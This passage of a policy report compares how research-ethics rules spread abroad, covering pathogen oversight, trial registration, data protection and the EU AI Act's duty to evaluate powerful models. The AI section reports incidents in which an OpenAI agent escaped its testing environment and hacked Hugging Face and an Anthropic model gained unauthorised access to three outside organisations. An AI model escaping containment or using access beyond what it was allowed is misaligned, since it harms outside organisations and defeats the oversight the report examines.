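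HHS ended the pause for its own grants in December 2017, when it adopted a new review framework. The framework covered research reasonably expected to create or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", meaning a pathogen that researchers had made more transmissible or virulent and that was likely to spread widely and cause serious disease in people. It applied regardless of which organism the researchers started with.

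Reviewers considered only four projects under this framework in seven years. They approved two with changes, funded only the less risky parts of a third and rejected the fourth. Yet 63 of 361 biosafety professionals at American institutions told Gillum and colleagues that their institution did research that might create such pathogens. Some of the 63 may have worked at the same institution or misunderstood the definition. Epstein sees two possible explanations for the gap, that staff did not understand the rule or that most of the research escaped it, and finds neither reassuring.

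The 2024 policy combined the dual-use and enhanced-pathogen rules. It extended special review to more studies but was narrower than a proposal that had alarmed many scientists, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in *The New York Times* that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of lax oversight, gave it an A minus. Epstein mainly objects that the policy dropped the No Blue Sky principle.

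### From suspension to a ban

The 2024 policy was due to take effect in May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. According to a notice summarised by the University of Maine, NIH ended its support for such projects in "countries of concern" and in countries without adequate oversight, and suspended its support for the rest. Reason (2025) reported that September that the order's deadlines had passed without a new policy.

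The United States Government (2026) published the replacement, its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, on 20 July 2026. The table gives the policy's rules for federally funded work.

| Type of research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Banned |
| Research that could become dangerous gain-of-function research | Allowed after an independent body reviews it |
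| Research in a country of concern, or abroad by a person or institution of concern | Banned |
| Other risky research in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after the agency assesses the threat and the institution's oversight |

The policy gave the government until mid-October to set up the review body and gave agencies until mid-November to issue guidance to institutions. Departments have until mid-January 2027 to complete their own rules. The 2025 suspension continues until both the rules and the reviews are in place. In September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the affected projects as paused.

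### Why the rules reach so few foreign laboratories

All these rules depend on federal funding. A laboratory in Lyon that works on French grants can ignore them, and so can a privately funded company in Boston. Extending them to private research would require new legislation or new regulations under existing law. The gap weakens the American position abroad, since the government cannot easily ask other countries to impose rules on private laboratories that it does not impose at home.

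Grants do impose some conditions on foreign laboratories, as they do for research on human subjects. NIH funded work on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology and decided that neither the 2014 pause nor the 2017 framework covered it. It still required the researchers to stop and report back if their altered viruses grew much better than the original. NIH has said that the viruses in this project were too different from the COVID-19 virus to have produced it. Epstein found no definitive evidence for either a natural or a laboratory origin of the pandemic.

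The dispute over the Wuhan grant also depended heavily on the definition of gain-of-function research. At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded such research in Wuhan, which Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute responsible, denied. Paul used the term for research that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci used it for research that required special review. A foreign funder that wanted to copy the American rule in 2021 would first have had to decide which definition to use.

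The newer rules give up some of the influence that grants provide. Once the United States refuses to fund any life sciences research in a country of concern, laboratories there have no American funding to lose by ignoring American standards. The change to NIH's foreign subawards has a similar effect when projects move back to the United States.

The 2026 policy reaches further than its predecessors in one respect, requiring any institution that receives federal life sciences funding to look for dangerous gain-of-function research paid for by other funders and report it every year. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. As worded, the rules also cover foreign recipients, so a university in Lima with one American grant might have to report on experiments paid for by Peru. It is not yet clear whether agencies will enforce the duty abroad.

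Unlike drug companies, which need the FDA to accept their foreign data, virologists rarely need a foreign regulator to accept their work. If a company later sells a vaccine that drew on their findings, regulators judge the vaccine and its trials, not the earlier virology. The United States therefore has to persuade other countries to follow its rules. According to MyChesCo's *HHS Bars Federal Funding for High-Risk Gain-of-Function Research*, the administration has called on them to adopt similar restrictions.

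### What other countries require

The Global Health Security Index scores countries on their preparations for epidemics. In 2021, the average score for oversight of dual-use research and a culture of responsible science was 2.6 out of 100. GHS Index's *Global preparedness* (2021) puts the averages for biosafety and immunisation at 20.9 and 63.3. If five of the 195 countries in the index had scored 100 and the rest zero, the average would have been about 2.6. The index relies on public information, so it may miss oversight that governments keep confidential.

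Comprehensive national laws on dual-use research are rare even in countries with the most secure laboratories. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* found them in only one of 27 countries with laboratories at biosafety level 4, the highest grade of containment.

In *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) compared public documents from ten other members of the G20 group of large economies with American standards. The documents from Australia, Canada and China matched most of the extra American precautions for high-risk pathogens and research, while those from the other seven matched fewer. GAO found no provision for overseeing dual-use research in the general guidance from Australia, China and the EU. GAO did not check whether any country enforced its documents, and an EU member state may have rules that EU-wide documents lack.

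Laboratory safety rules are much more alike. GAO notes that many countries grade containment on a scale similar to the four American biosafety levels, and nine of the ten members had at least roughly comparable rules on biosafety programmes and staff training. The American manual on these levels is only advisory, so no gatekeeper forced anyone to follow it. GAO did not trace who copied whom, but a likely reason is that laboratory accidents harm the laboratory's own staff first, so employers have their own interest in good safety rules. Dual-use review mainly protects people outside the laboratory, while researchers face the delays and lost projects.

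The WHO has not filled the gap. Its 2010 guidance endorsed a "country-based approach", and during the H5N1 dispute the organization avoided taking on wider responsibility for oversight, according to *Antipodal Biosecurity*, a 2014 comparison of American and Australian rules. In 2022 the WHO published a fuller but non-binding *Global Guidance Framework for the Responsible Use of the Life Sciences*, urging governments and institutions to identify and reduce the risks of misuse. The King's College count came a year later, too soon to judge the framework's effect, but the gaps that GAO found in 2026 give little sign of rapid change.

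*Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* describes a free online questionnaire from the Dutch Biosecurity Office, with 15 yes-or-no questions that researchers can use to judge whether their project has dual-use potential. The questionnaire can spread without a treaty or a gatekeeper, but only among people already willing to use it.

### Journals as a last check

Medical journals made trial registration common within months, but each journal decided for itself how to handle security risks in pathogen papers. In February 2003, a group of editors and scientists published a joint statement on security in several leading journals. They accepted that the harm from publishing a paper might occasionally outweigh the benefit, and that an editor should then ask for changes or refuse it.

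Few journals prepared for such cases. *One Study, Two Paths* reports that Resnik and colleagues at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences later surveyed a random sample of 400 life sciences journals. Of the 155 that replied, 7.7% had a written policy on dual-use papers, and 5.8%, or nine journals, had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years. One editor had handled dual-use papers without ever having heard the term. Another seemed to think a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review.

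As with the transplant papers, nobody can count how many papers journals have refused or altered on security grounds. The number is probably very small, because so few journals review papers for security risks. In the best-known case, the board first recommended removing details from two H5N1 papers, then supported publishing both in full.

Editors could require researchers to register a trial before enrolling the first patient, but they learn of a pathogen experiment only after it is over. By then the altered virus exists, and refusing to publish does nothing to prevent a laboratory accident. Refusal can limit misuse only if the findings stay secret, which is unlikely once colleagues and reviewers have seen them. The author can also try another journal. Editors of leading journals have little reason to refuse anyway, because they want surprising results on feared diseases.

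Journals could copy the method that worked for trials by refusing any paper whose authors cannot show that an independent body approved the experiment before it began. This rule would cover privately funded work and laboratories abroad. The 2026 American policy says only that editors "could consider" stricter review of papers on potentially dangerous gain-of-function research.

### Whether bad design held the rules back

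Many virologists say the rules have spread little because they are bad rules. In 2014 Scientists for Science, a group that included the leaders of both H5N1 teams, argued that laboratories could study dangerous pathogens safely and that nobody could accurately weigh the risks and benefits of this research because its results are often unexpected. Some researchers also object to rules triggered by what an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce, saying they would not need the experiment if they knew the outcome.

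Complaints about vagueness come from both sides. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) supports strong oversight but says the new categories are broad enough to impede the response to future outbreaks. Lipsitch, who wants stricter controls, said the outcome could range from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, from the Society of Environmental Journalists.

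Epstein answers the objection about prediction by pointing out that a rule meant to prevent a dangerous experiment has to apply before anyone knows the result, so reviewers must rely on reasonable expectations. The claim that the rules were too burdensome is also weak, at least for the years before 2025, because four reviews in seven years under the 2017 framework can't have held back much virology.

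Poor design explains part of the failure to spread, because governments and scientific societies are less likely to imitate a rule that American experts dispute and Washington keeps rewriting. But it does not explain why so few countries wrote better rules of their own. And researchers will follow a rule they dislike when their grants depend on it, as they do with the American rules on human subjects.

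## What separates the rules that spread from those that stalled

Medical journals spread trial registration quickly but did little to keep prisoners' organs out of transplant research. American grants have spread ethics committee review to hospitals abroad, but they spread the review of dangerous pathogen experiments almost nowhere. Since journals and American funders each spread one rule far more than the other, their power alone cannot explain which rules spread.

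The table sets the seven cases side by side, roughly from the widest spread to the narrowest.

| Rule | Gatekeeper (what it could withhold) | Proof it accepted | Who bore the cost | Spread in law | Spread in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good clinical practice | Drug regulators (approval) | Trial records, open to inspection | Sponsors | Wide, including China | Wide in trials meant for strict markets |
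| Trial registration | Leading medical journals (publication) | Dated entry in a public registry | Investigators and sponsors, a little | Wide after 2005 | Wide, but often late or vague |
| EU data protection | European Commission and regulators (data transfers, the EU market) | An equivalent national law; companies' policies and visible conduct | Companies and foreign governments | Wide, with patchy enforcement | Partial; most American sites favoured Europeans |
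| EU ban on animal-tested cosmetics | National authorities (sale in the EU) | The company's safety file | Manufacturers, who lose some new ingredients | Many countries, with varying scope | Partial; China made most tests avoidable |
| US human subjects rules | US agencies (grants) | Signed assurance, committee approval | Foreign institutions | Hard to attribute | In funded studies; unknown beyond them |
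| Ban on research with executed prisoners' organs | Journals and societies (publication, membership) | Authors' own statements | Chinese hospitals, at first most of their organ supply | Chinese policy, no explicit statutory ban | Disputed |
| Pathogen research oversight | US agencies (grants) | Review of the proposal | Researchers, through delays and lost projects | Little | Little outside US-funded work |

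### Five conditions against seven cases

Five conditions might explain the order of the rows. The ratings below are rough.

| Rule | Gatekeeper few can avoid | Proof cheap to give and check | Two versions cost more than one | Little local conflict | Penalty that lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good clinical practice | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trial registration | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
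| Data protection | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Cosmetics | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Human subjects | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Transplant research | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| Pathogen research | No | No | No | No | No |

Good clinical practice and trial registration meet nearly every condition, and the transplant and pathogen rules meet almost none, so those four cases cannot show which condition matters most. The three cases that meet some of the conditions are more informative.

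**The gatekeeper is hard to avoid.** Data protection and cosmetics rules spread widely in law although they meet few of the other conditions. In both cases, the EU controlled a market that large companies would not give up. Access may still be worth less than it seems. Ferracane et al. (2023) estimate that countries with an EU adequacy decision have 6 to 14% more digital trade, but most of that comes from the arrangements with the United States, so Brazil may gain less. Refusing access also hurts the gatekeeper. *EU adequacy assessments*, a study of successful and failed applications, concludes that the European Commission used to weigh trade in its decisions and so approved countries that fell short of EU standards. Schwartz (2019) likewise describes the Commission negotiating and accepting varied routes to adequacy.

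**Rules spread more easily when compliance is easy to prove and check.** California can measure what comes out of a car's exhaust, but nobody can tell by examining a face cream whether a laboratory tested it on rabbits. *Trade-based Diffusion of Labor Rights* (Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash, 2009) explains this as the difference between product standards, which concern a good's physical features, and process standards, which concern how it was made. Nearly all the rules in the seven cases are process standards, so the gatekeeper has to rely on a record of the process.

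People abroad then supply the record but often do little more. Investigators registered their trials but left the primary outcome vague, and institutions signed assurances that gave US officials no information about the quality of their ethics committees. Transplant journals had no trustworthy record to ask for. Good clinical practice is the exception, because sponsors need regulators to believe their data and therefore pay for the checks themselves.

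**Two versions cost more than one.** This condition is most useful for explaining conduct that the gatekeeper does not control. It holds for a multinational drug trial, but not for a hospital with several funders or a website that can detect where its visitors are. It is less useful for predicting which companies will choose a single standard, since Frankenreiter found single standards more often among the large websites that can best afford two.

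Rules spread more easily when they conflict little with local law or interests. China's rabbit tests and its transplant hospitals' need for organs each conflicted directly with a foreign rule, and practice changed once domestic interests did. Conflict can also narrow a rule without stopping its spread. India copied much of the GDPR but gave its own government broad exemptions. This explanation is easy to overuse, though, because every stalled rule had opponents. The GDPR had many too, and it imposed high compliance costs on companies, according to *The GDPR and International Trade* (2025) by Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, but governments still copied it.

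**A penalty that lasts** is the weakest of the five. Investigators registered trials without the threat of a legal penalty, while many sponsors ignored the duty to report results despite the threat of fines. It seems to matter more whether the gatekeeper still has something the other side wants. Argentina and Canada have left old privacy laws in place since they obtained adequacy decisions. Similarly, a study by Kim found that countries strengthened labour protections more before they ratified an American trade agreement than afterwards. Work on EU agreements, which rely more on cooperation and support, found the opposite. *Do Labor Provisions in Trade Agreements Improve Labor Rights?* (Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso, 2026) reviews both.

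The human subjects rules had one advantage over the pathogen rules that the conditions leave out. NIH and the FDA both require an ethics committee's approval, and ClinicalTrials.gov required it of foreign trials. A hospital in Lima can satisfy all three by setting up one committee, while a laboratory that sets up a panel to review dangerous experiments satisfies at most one American funder.

### Procedures spread further than contested substance

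Foreign researchers and companies adopted registration, committee approval, consent forms and monitoring. They were much slower to accept limits on placebos, a duty to keep treating patients after a trial, or the claim that a condemned prisoner can never consent. Websites outside Europe added privacy notices more readily than they gave up tracking.

*Environmental Policy Convergence* (Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer, 2008) offers an indirect test by comparing 40 environmental policies in 24 industrialised countries between 1970 and 2000. It scored each of the 276 pairs of countries on whether both had a policy, whether both used the same type of instrument (such as a ban or a tax), and how close their numerical limits were. Governments agreed that there should be a limit on a pollutant well before they agreed on the number. By 2000 the average pair was 65% similar on having the policies and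 61% on instruments, but only 33% on the limits. Even among items that no international law required, similarity had reached 45%.

The distinction between procedure and substance does not fully explain which rules spread, because two of the seven cases do not fit it. Review of pathogen research is purely procedural, in that a scientist submits a proposal and waits for approval, yet few countries adopted it. Legislatures from India to Brazil passed versions of the cosmetics ban, a purely substantive rule, helped by animal-free tests.

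Procedures may also spread because they leave records. If so, the pattern mostly restates the condition that compliance must be easy to prove. The pathogen case fits this explanation, because a laboratory abroad rarely has to show its review to anybody.

### Governments copy laws more readily than enforcement

Egypt gave its citizens detailed data rights without a regulator to enforce them, and South Korean websites largely ignore a consent rule that resembles Europe's. Pisa, writing for the OECD, describes the same problem across low- and middle-income countries, where data protection laws spread rapidly but the systems meant to apply them often fall short. The EU's adequacy test, used to judge whether another country's privacy laws are good enough for it to receive personal data, has also become a model. Chander and Schwartz count more than sixty countries outside the EU that now use such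 a test, but these countries apply it inconsistently.

Labour rights provide the best statistical evidence. Greenhill and his colleagues followed 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002 and scored each on workers' collective rights, such as forming unions and striking, once for its laws and once for what happened in practice. They then calculated the average score of each country's customers, weighted by exports:

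$$T_i = \sum_j L_j \times \frac{\text{exports from } i \text{ to } j}{\text{total exports of } i}$$

Here $L_j$ is the score of customer $j$. A country that sends three quarters of its exports to a customer scoring 24 and the rest to one scoring 16 gets a $T$ of 22.

When $T$ for laws was one point higher, the exporting country's own laws scored about 0.3 points better three years later. For practice, the figure was 0.13, and the researchers could not distinguish the effect from zero at shorter intervals. A country's total trade made no clear difference. The evidence is weaker in a version of the model that relied on changes within each country, where Greenhill and colleagues report a significant link only after leaving out income and population.

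Countries with improving labour rights may also be the ones that win trade agreements, which would make the agreements look effective when they are not. Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso used a statistical technique designed to separate this pattern from the agreements' own effects, with data on 105 developing countries from 1995 to 2021. Labour clauses backed by a dispute procedure improved the law but had no detectable effect on practice, so they widened the gap between the two. Clauses without such backing changed neither law nor practice. The studies they review do not all agree. One found that Latin American countries hired more labour inspectors and carried out more inspections after signing trade agreements with the United States, because labour agencies received larger budgets. Another found that agreements with joint institutions for cooperation improved conditions in practice too.

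In trial registration and good clinical practice, researchers followed the rules before governments made them law. Investigators registered trials before most governments required it, and Chinese hospitals took part in multinational trials years before China's 2026 regulation. The order probably depends on whom the gatekeeper deals with. A government can satisfy much of a foreign demand by passing a statute, and the cost of enforcing it comes later. Journals and sponsors dealt directly with investigators, who had to follow the rules to get what they wanted. So law comes before practice where the pressure falls on governments, but that order should not be expected where it falls on the people who do the work.

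### Rival explanations

Shared reactions to scandals clearly affected the timing of several rules, but they explain the rules' form less well. Two legislatures angry about the same leak have no reason to choose the same phrases, so researchers look for borrowed wording as a sign of copying. For *The Global Dominance of European Competition Law Over American Antitrust Law*, Bradford, Chilton and colleagues (2019) had coders search national competition laws for phrases distinctive of EU or American law. Among laws outside the EU, the share containing only European phrases rose from zero in 1960 to 51% by 2010, while the share containing only American phrases fell from 22% to 10%.

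Data protection laws show less direct borrowing. *The Political Economy of Data Protection Laws* (McNicholas and Crum, 2024) measured how far the laws' texts overlap and found them growing more alike, but more in regional clusters than as copies of the GDPR. The four most similar pairs of laws were only 3.5 years apart on average, which McNicholas and Crum take as a sign that legislators copied without waiting for results. Short gaps are weaker evidence of copying than shared wording, because a common scandal or adviser could also lead countries to pass laws at about the same time.

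Some rules may have spread because countries became able to run regulators and ethics committees. This could account for much of the growth in African ethics committees, which nobody has firmly linked to American grants. It does not explain the spread of data protection laws well, because many governments passed a law without setting up a regulator. Bradford and her colleagues found that a country's population, income per person and level of democracy did little to predict whether its competition law resembled Europe's, though they cannot rule out that governments reached similar conclusions independently.

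Holzinger and colleagues tried to separate the influence of professional networks from that of treaties and economic competition. They measured communication by countries' shared membership of international organisations, weighted by how much the members interact. Treaties and EU law had the strongest effect on how similar two countries' policies became. Communication had a clear effect on whether countries had a policy, but its effect on the exact limits was weak and slightly negative. Trade between two countries made no clear difference. This fits the finding by Marotta-Wurgler and Davis that an office in the EU best predicted European protections in a company's American privacy policy. However, networks work alongside gatekeepers, as the privacy lawyers in those offices had jobs partly because the GDPR threatened fines.

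Most of the gatekeepers in the seven cases are American or European, so market size, rather than the five conditions, could explain why their rules spread. Competition law is a useful check. The United States also has a huge market, and its statute is 67 years older than the EU's, yet countries copied Europe. Bradford and colleagues credit the EU's detailed text, which is easy to reuse, and its trade agreements. Of those 88 agreements, 64 require a competition law. The agreements are treaties, so part of this influence falls outside the treaty-free spread this report examines.

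Political ties also matter. *Enforcing International Labor Law with Trade Incentives* (2025) examines cases in which the United States threatened countries' trade benefits over labour rights. The best predictor of success was whether the accused country was a political ally, measured by its United Nations votes, which suggests that reputation mattered more than coercion. This evidence suggests that American pathogen rules are least likely to spread to countries of concern.

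Researchers can tell the mechanisms apart more easily when many similar governments face the same choice. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, studied three types of antismoking rule in the 675 largest American cities from 1975 to 2000. They found signs that cities learned from earlier adopters, competed with their neighbours, imitated larger cities and responded to pressure from state governments, though imitation faded soonest. Cities in one country share a language and a legal system, so the balance of these four mechanisms may differ between countries, but more than one probably operates there too.

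### Limits of the comparison

Seven cases are too few to show how much each of the five conditions matters, particularly when the conditions tend to appear together. The cases are also a biased sample, because people write about rules that spread dramatically or failed conspicuously and rarely study one that a few neighbouring countries quietly copied. Anyone who rates the conditions today also knows the outcomes, and may score the proof as "cheap" because the rule succeeded. A fairer test would start with every ethics rule that a few countries adopted in one decade, for example the 1990s, rate each rule from documents of the time, and only then check whether it spread abroad.

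Some outcomes are unsettled. China took twelve years to move from its first cosmetics exemption to its latest. Mercer thinks it is too soon to say the EU has won the contest over privacy law while the United States is still working out its own approach.

Gilardi (2016) warns that diffusion researchers care more about the process than the result, and similar rules in two countries are not enough to establish the process. Overlapping channels make the process even harder to trace. In a single year, a hospital in Lima might run one trial on an NIH grant, another for a company seeking FDA approval, and a third that its investigators hope to publish in *The Lancet*. An auditor would find an ethics committee, signed consent forms and three registry entries, but could not tell from the files whether the funder, the regulator or the journal was responsible for each.

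## The European duty to evaluate advanced AI models: market access so far

Since August 2025, EU law has required developers of the most powerful AI models to test them for dangerous capabilities, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the requirement. Most of those developers are American or Chinese. The EU's leverage over them is access to European customers, as with the GDPR and the ban on animal-tested cosmetics.

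### Testing, reporting and passing

An AI safety evaluation tests a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. For example, testers might measure how far the model gets in breaking into a copy of a company's network. In red-teaming, they try to make the model do things its developer trained it to refuse. A controllability test checks whether people can stop the model while it is working. A human uplift test measures how much the model adds to what people can already do, by giving two groups of volunteers the same task and letting only one group use the model.

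Suppose that in an uplift test, volunteers with an internet connection complete 30% of the steps of a laboratory procedure, and volunteers who also have the model complete 55%. A duty to test requires the developer to run the test. Under a duty to report, the developer must also tell a regulator or the public about the 25-point difference. Under a duty to pass, it may not release the model while the difference exceeds a limit, say 20 points.

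A duty to pass a test is the hardest to write, because somebody has to choose the limit and defend it. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found that most rules calling for tests name the kind of test but not the benchmark or the result that would count as failure. A developer can then comply by choosing an easy test, much as drug companies registered trials with outcomes as vague as "clinical response".

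### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines "general-purpose AI" models as those that can perform a wide range of tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT. It places extra duties on models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has it if training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips that each performed $10^{15}$ operations a second would take about twelve days to reach that number. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk on other grounds.

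Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. It must also protect the model against theft and attack, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out a procedure for meeting these duties. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer identifies the risks its model could pose, such as major accidents, help with biological weapons and loss of human control. It evaluates the model for these risks, compares the results with criteria it has set in advance, does not proceed if the risk is unacceptable, and reports to the AI Office. In the uplift example, the developer would have to run the test, report the 25-point result and hold the model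 back if it failed, but it would have chosen the 20-point limit itself.

Schwab and colleagues note that even the European duty does not require third-party testing. The Code calls for independent evaluators but allows exceptions.

The Code binds only developers that sign it, but those that don't sign still have to meet Article 55. Signing helps a developer demonstrate compliance, but only an official European standard would create a legal presumption of compliance, and none yet exists for these models. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects developers to sign the Code or otherwise follow its chapters.

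Most of the relevant developers have signed the code of practice, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Signatories in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The delay to the AI Act applies to its rules on "high-risk" systems, while the duty to evaluate models kept its dates. The high-risk rules cover uses such as hiring, credit and health care, and they apply whether or not the underlying model is powerful. Amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

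### What the AI Office has done with its powers

Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, goes through the Commission's powers article by article.

| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Demand access to a model, and test it or have experts test it |
| 93 | Order a developer to reduce risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU |
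| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A developer also risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer to a request or refuses access to a model. Before issuing an order, the Commission normally holds a formal dialogue in which the developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. An implementing regulation in force since 10 August 2026 covers the technical means of access and the choice of independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

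Article 93 comes close to requiring that models pass their evaluations, but it applies case by case. The Commission can remove a model from the market if it considers the model too dangerous, but developers have no published score they can use to predict that judgment.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Office had asked developers how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The Office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

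Pressure increased after several incidents involving AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. Over the summer an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Separately, a model from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

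In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. They had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, citing Euronews). The Commission's expert panel also held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*).

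Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both models were undergoing tests. If the exemption applies, the EU requires developers to test their models but can't regulate how safely they do it. The Commission evidently takes a broader view, because it has asked whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

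By early December, the Commission had publicly used only its power to request information. Staffing may be one reason. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. But the Office has far fewer places to check than the FDA, since only a few dozen companies develop such models.

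### Copies in other countries

Schwab and colleagues looked for similar rules in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, Britain, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya, up to 30 July 2026. They left out the United States and China because they wanted places that host no developer of the most advanced models. They recorded each provision on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting uses and reporting serious incidents.

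Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, only six (about 4%) were binding, and 90 allowed or required developers and users of AI to assess themselves.

The study's abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but its detailed findings count Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 Framework Act as a binding provision that applies to them. That article largely concerns support for certification and asks companies to try to have high-impact AI certified before they offer it, which may be why the abstract omits it. Korea's act is the closest in the sample to the EU's Article 55. It also requires AI businesses, including developers, to assess and manage risks, though it doesn't name catastrophic risks such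 as biological weapons.

Outside Korea, governments that have copied parts of the EU's AI Act have taken up its category of high-risk systems, whose rules the EU itself has postponed. None has adopted the Act's category of general-purpose models by name. Countries without a leading developer have an obvious reason to focus on high-risk systems. A Chilean regulator can find the bank that uses an AI system to assess loans, but the model's developer may have no office in Chile.

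Bills in Chile, Brazil, Nigeria and Kenya would impose evaluation duties on developers, but none has passed. One Chilean expert said the government's bill was closely modelled on the EU's Act and that universities, businesses and civil society groups had all opposed it at public hearings. The Chilean administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported the bill.

Governments have found it easier to set up institutions that test AI models than to require testing. Eleven of the jurisdictions have such a body, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute evaluates models that companies choose to submit, and it can't compel a developer to change one.

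Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that their study is somewhat biased towards the EU, because they built their categories partly from the AI Act. They also recorded what the rules say, not how they are applied. Neither limitation can explain why the study found so few binding duties, since categories drawn from the Act would have made it easy to find a government that had copied Article 55.

### California, New York and the compute threshold

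Two American states have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53 was signed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027. The legislature's version would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed that ban, so neither law forbids deploying a model because it is too risky.

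| | EU, Article 55 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | $10^{25}$, as a presumption | $10^{26}$ | $10^{26}$ |
| Duty to test | Yes | Developer must publish its own safety framework and follow it | Similar to California |
| Duty to report | Serious incidents without undue delay | Summary of risk assessments at release; incidents normally within 15 days | Incidents within 72 hours |
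| Duty to pass | No fixed limit, but the Commission can withdraw a model | No | No |
| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

California's fullest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer there has to test its models because it committed to do so in its own published framework, which it can revise.

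The state laws are weak evidence of European influence. According to Schwab and colleagues, a 2026 comparison by Gomez and colleagues found that SB 53's central terms, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", have no direct counterpart in the EU's law. Its threshold is ten times higher than the EU's and matches one in a 2023 American executive order. California's legislature appears to have worked on the same problem from American sources, judging by the test of borrowed wording that researchers used for competition law.

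All three thresholds become less effective as algorithms improve, because a model of a given ability needs less compute. If the compute needed fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes $10^{26}$ operations today would take about $10^{25}$ in two years, far below the American threshold and barely above the EU's.

The EU can respond because its compute threshold only creates a presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities. But the Commission would need evidence of those capabilities, which comes largely from the evaluations that designation is supposed to trigger.

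The twenty-jurisdiction study has the same weakness. It treated France and Canada as having no frontier developer because estimates put the models of Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere below $10^{26}$ operations. As algorithms improve, a fixed compute threshold becomes a poorer guide to which companies build the most capable models.

### Companies that cite the Act

Some evidence seems to show the AI Act spreading in practice. The Thomson Reuters Foundation collected data on the AI policies of 2,973 companies worldwide, and 47% of those that cited the Act were headquartered outside the EU. Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that these companies have no legal obligation to follow it.

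Only 13% of the companies, or about 386, had a formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those, or about 205, cited the Act. The 47% is a share of these 205, so it represents about 96 companies, or roughly 3% of the sample. About 34 of the 96 are American. The foundation describes the effect as visible but not yet broad.

The Act applies to foreign organisations whose AI systems people use in the EU, as Hajdari's article explains, so many of the 96 may be citing a law they have to obey, which would be extraterritorial application rather than spread in practice.

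A citation also doesn't show that a company tests anything, since it may appear in a list of legal risks for investors or describe a plan. Few of the companies are likely to develop large models, so most were probably thinking of the high-risk rules, which were then due to apply in August 2026. Only 12.4% of all companies in the sample had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions.

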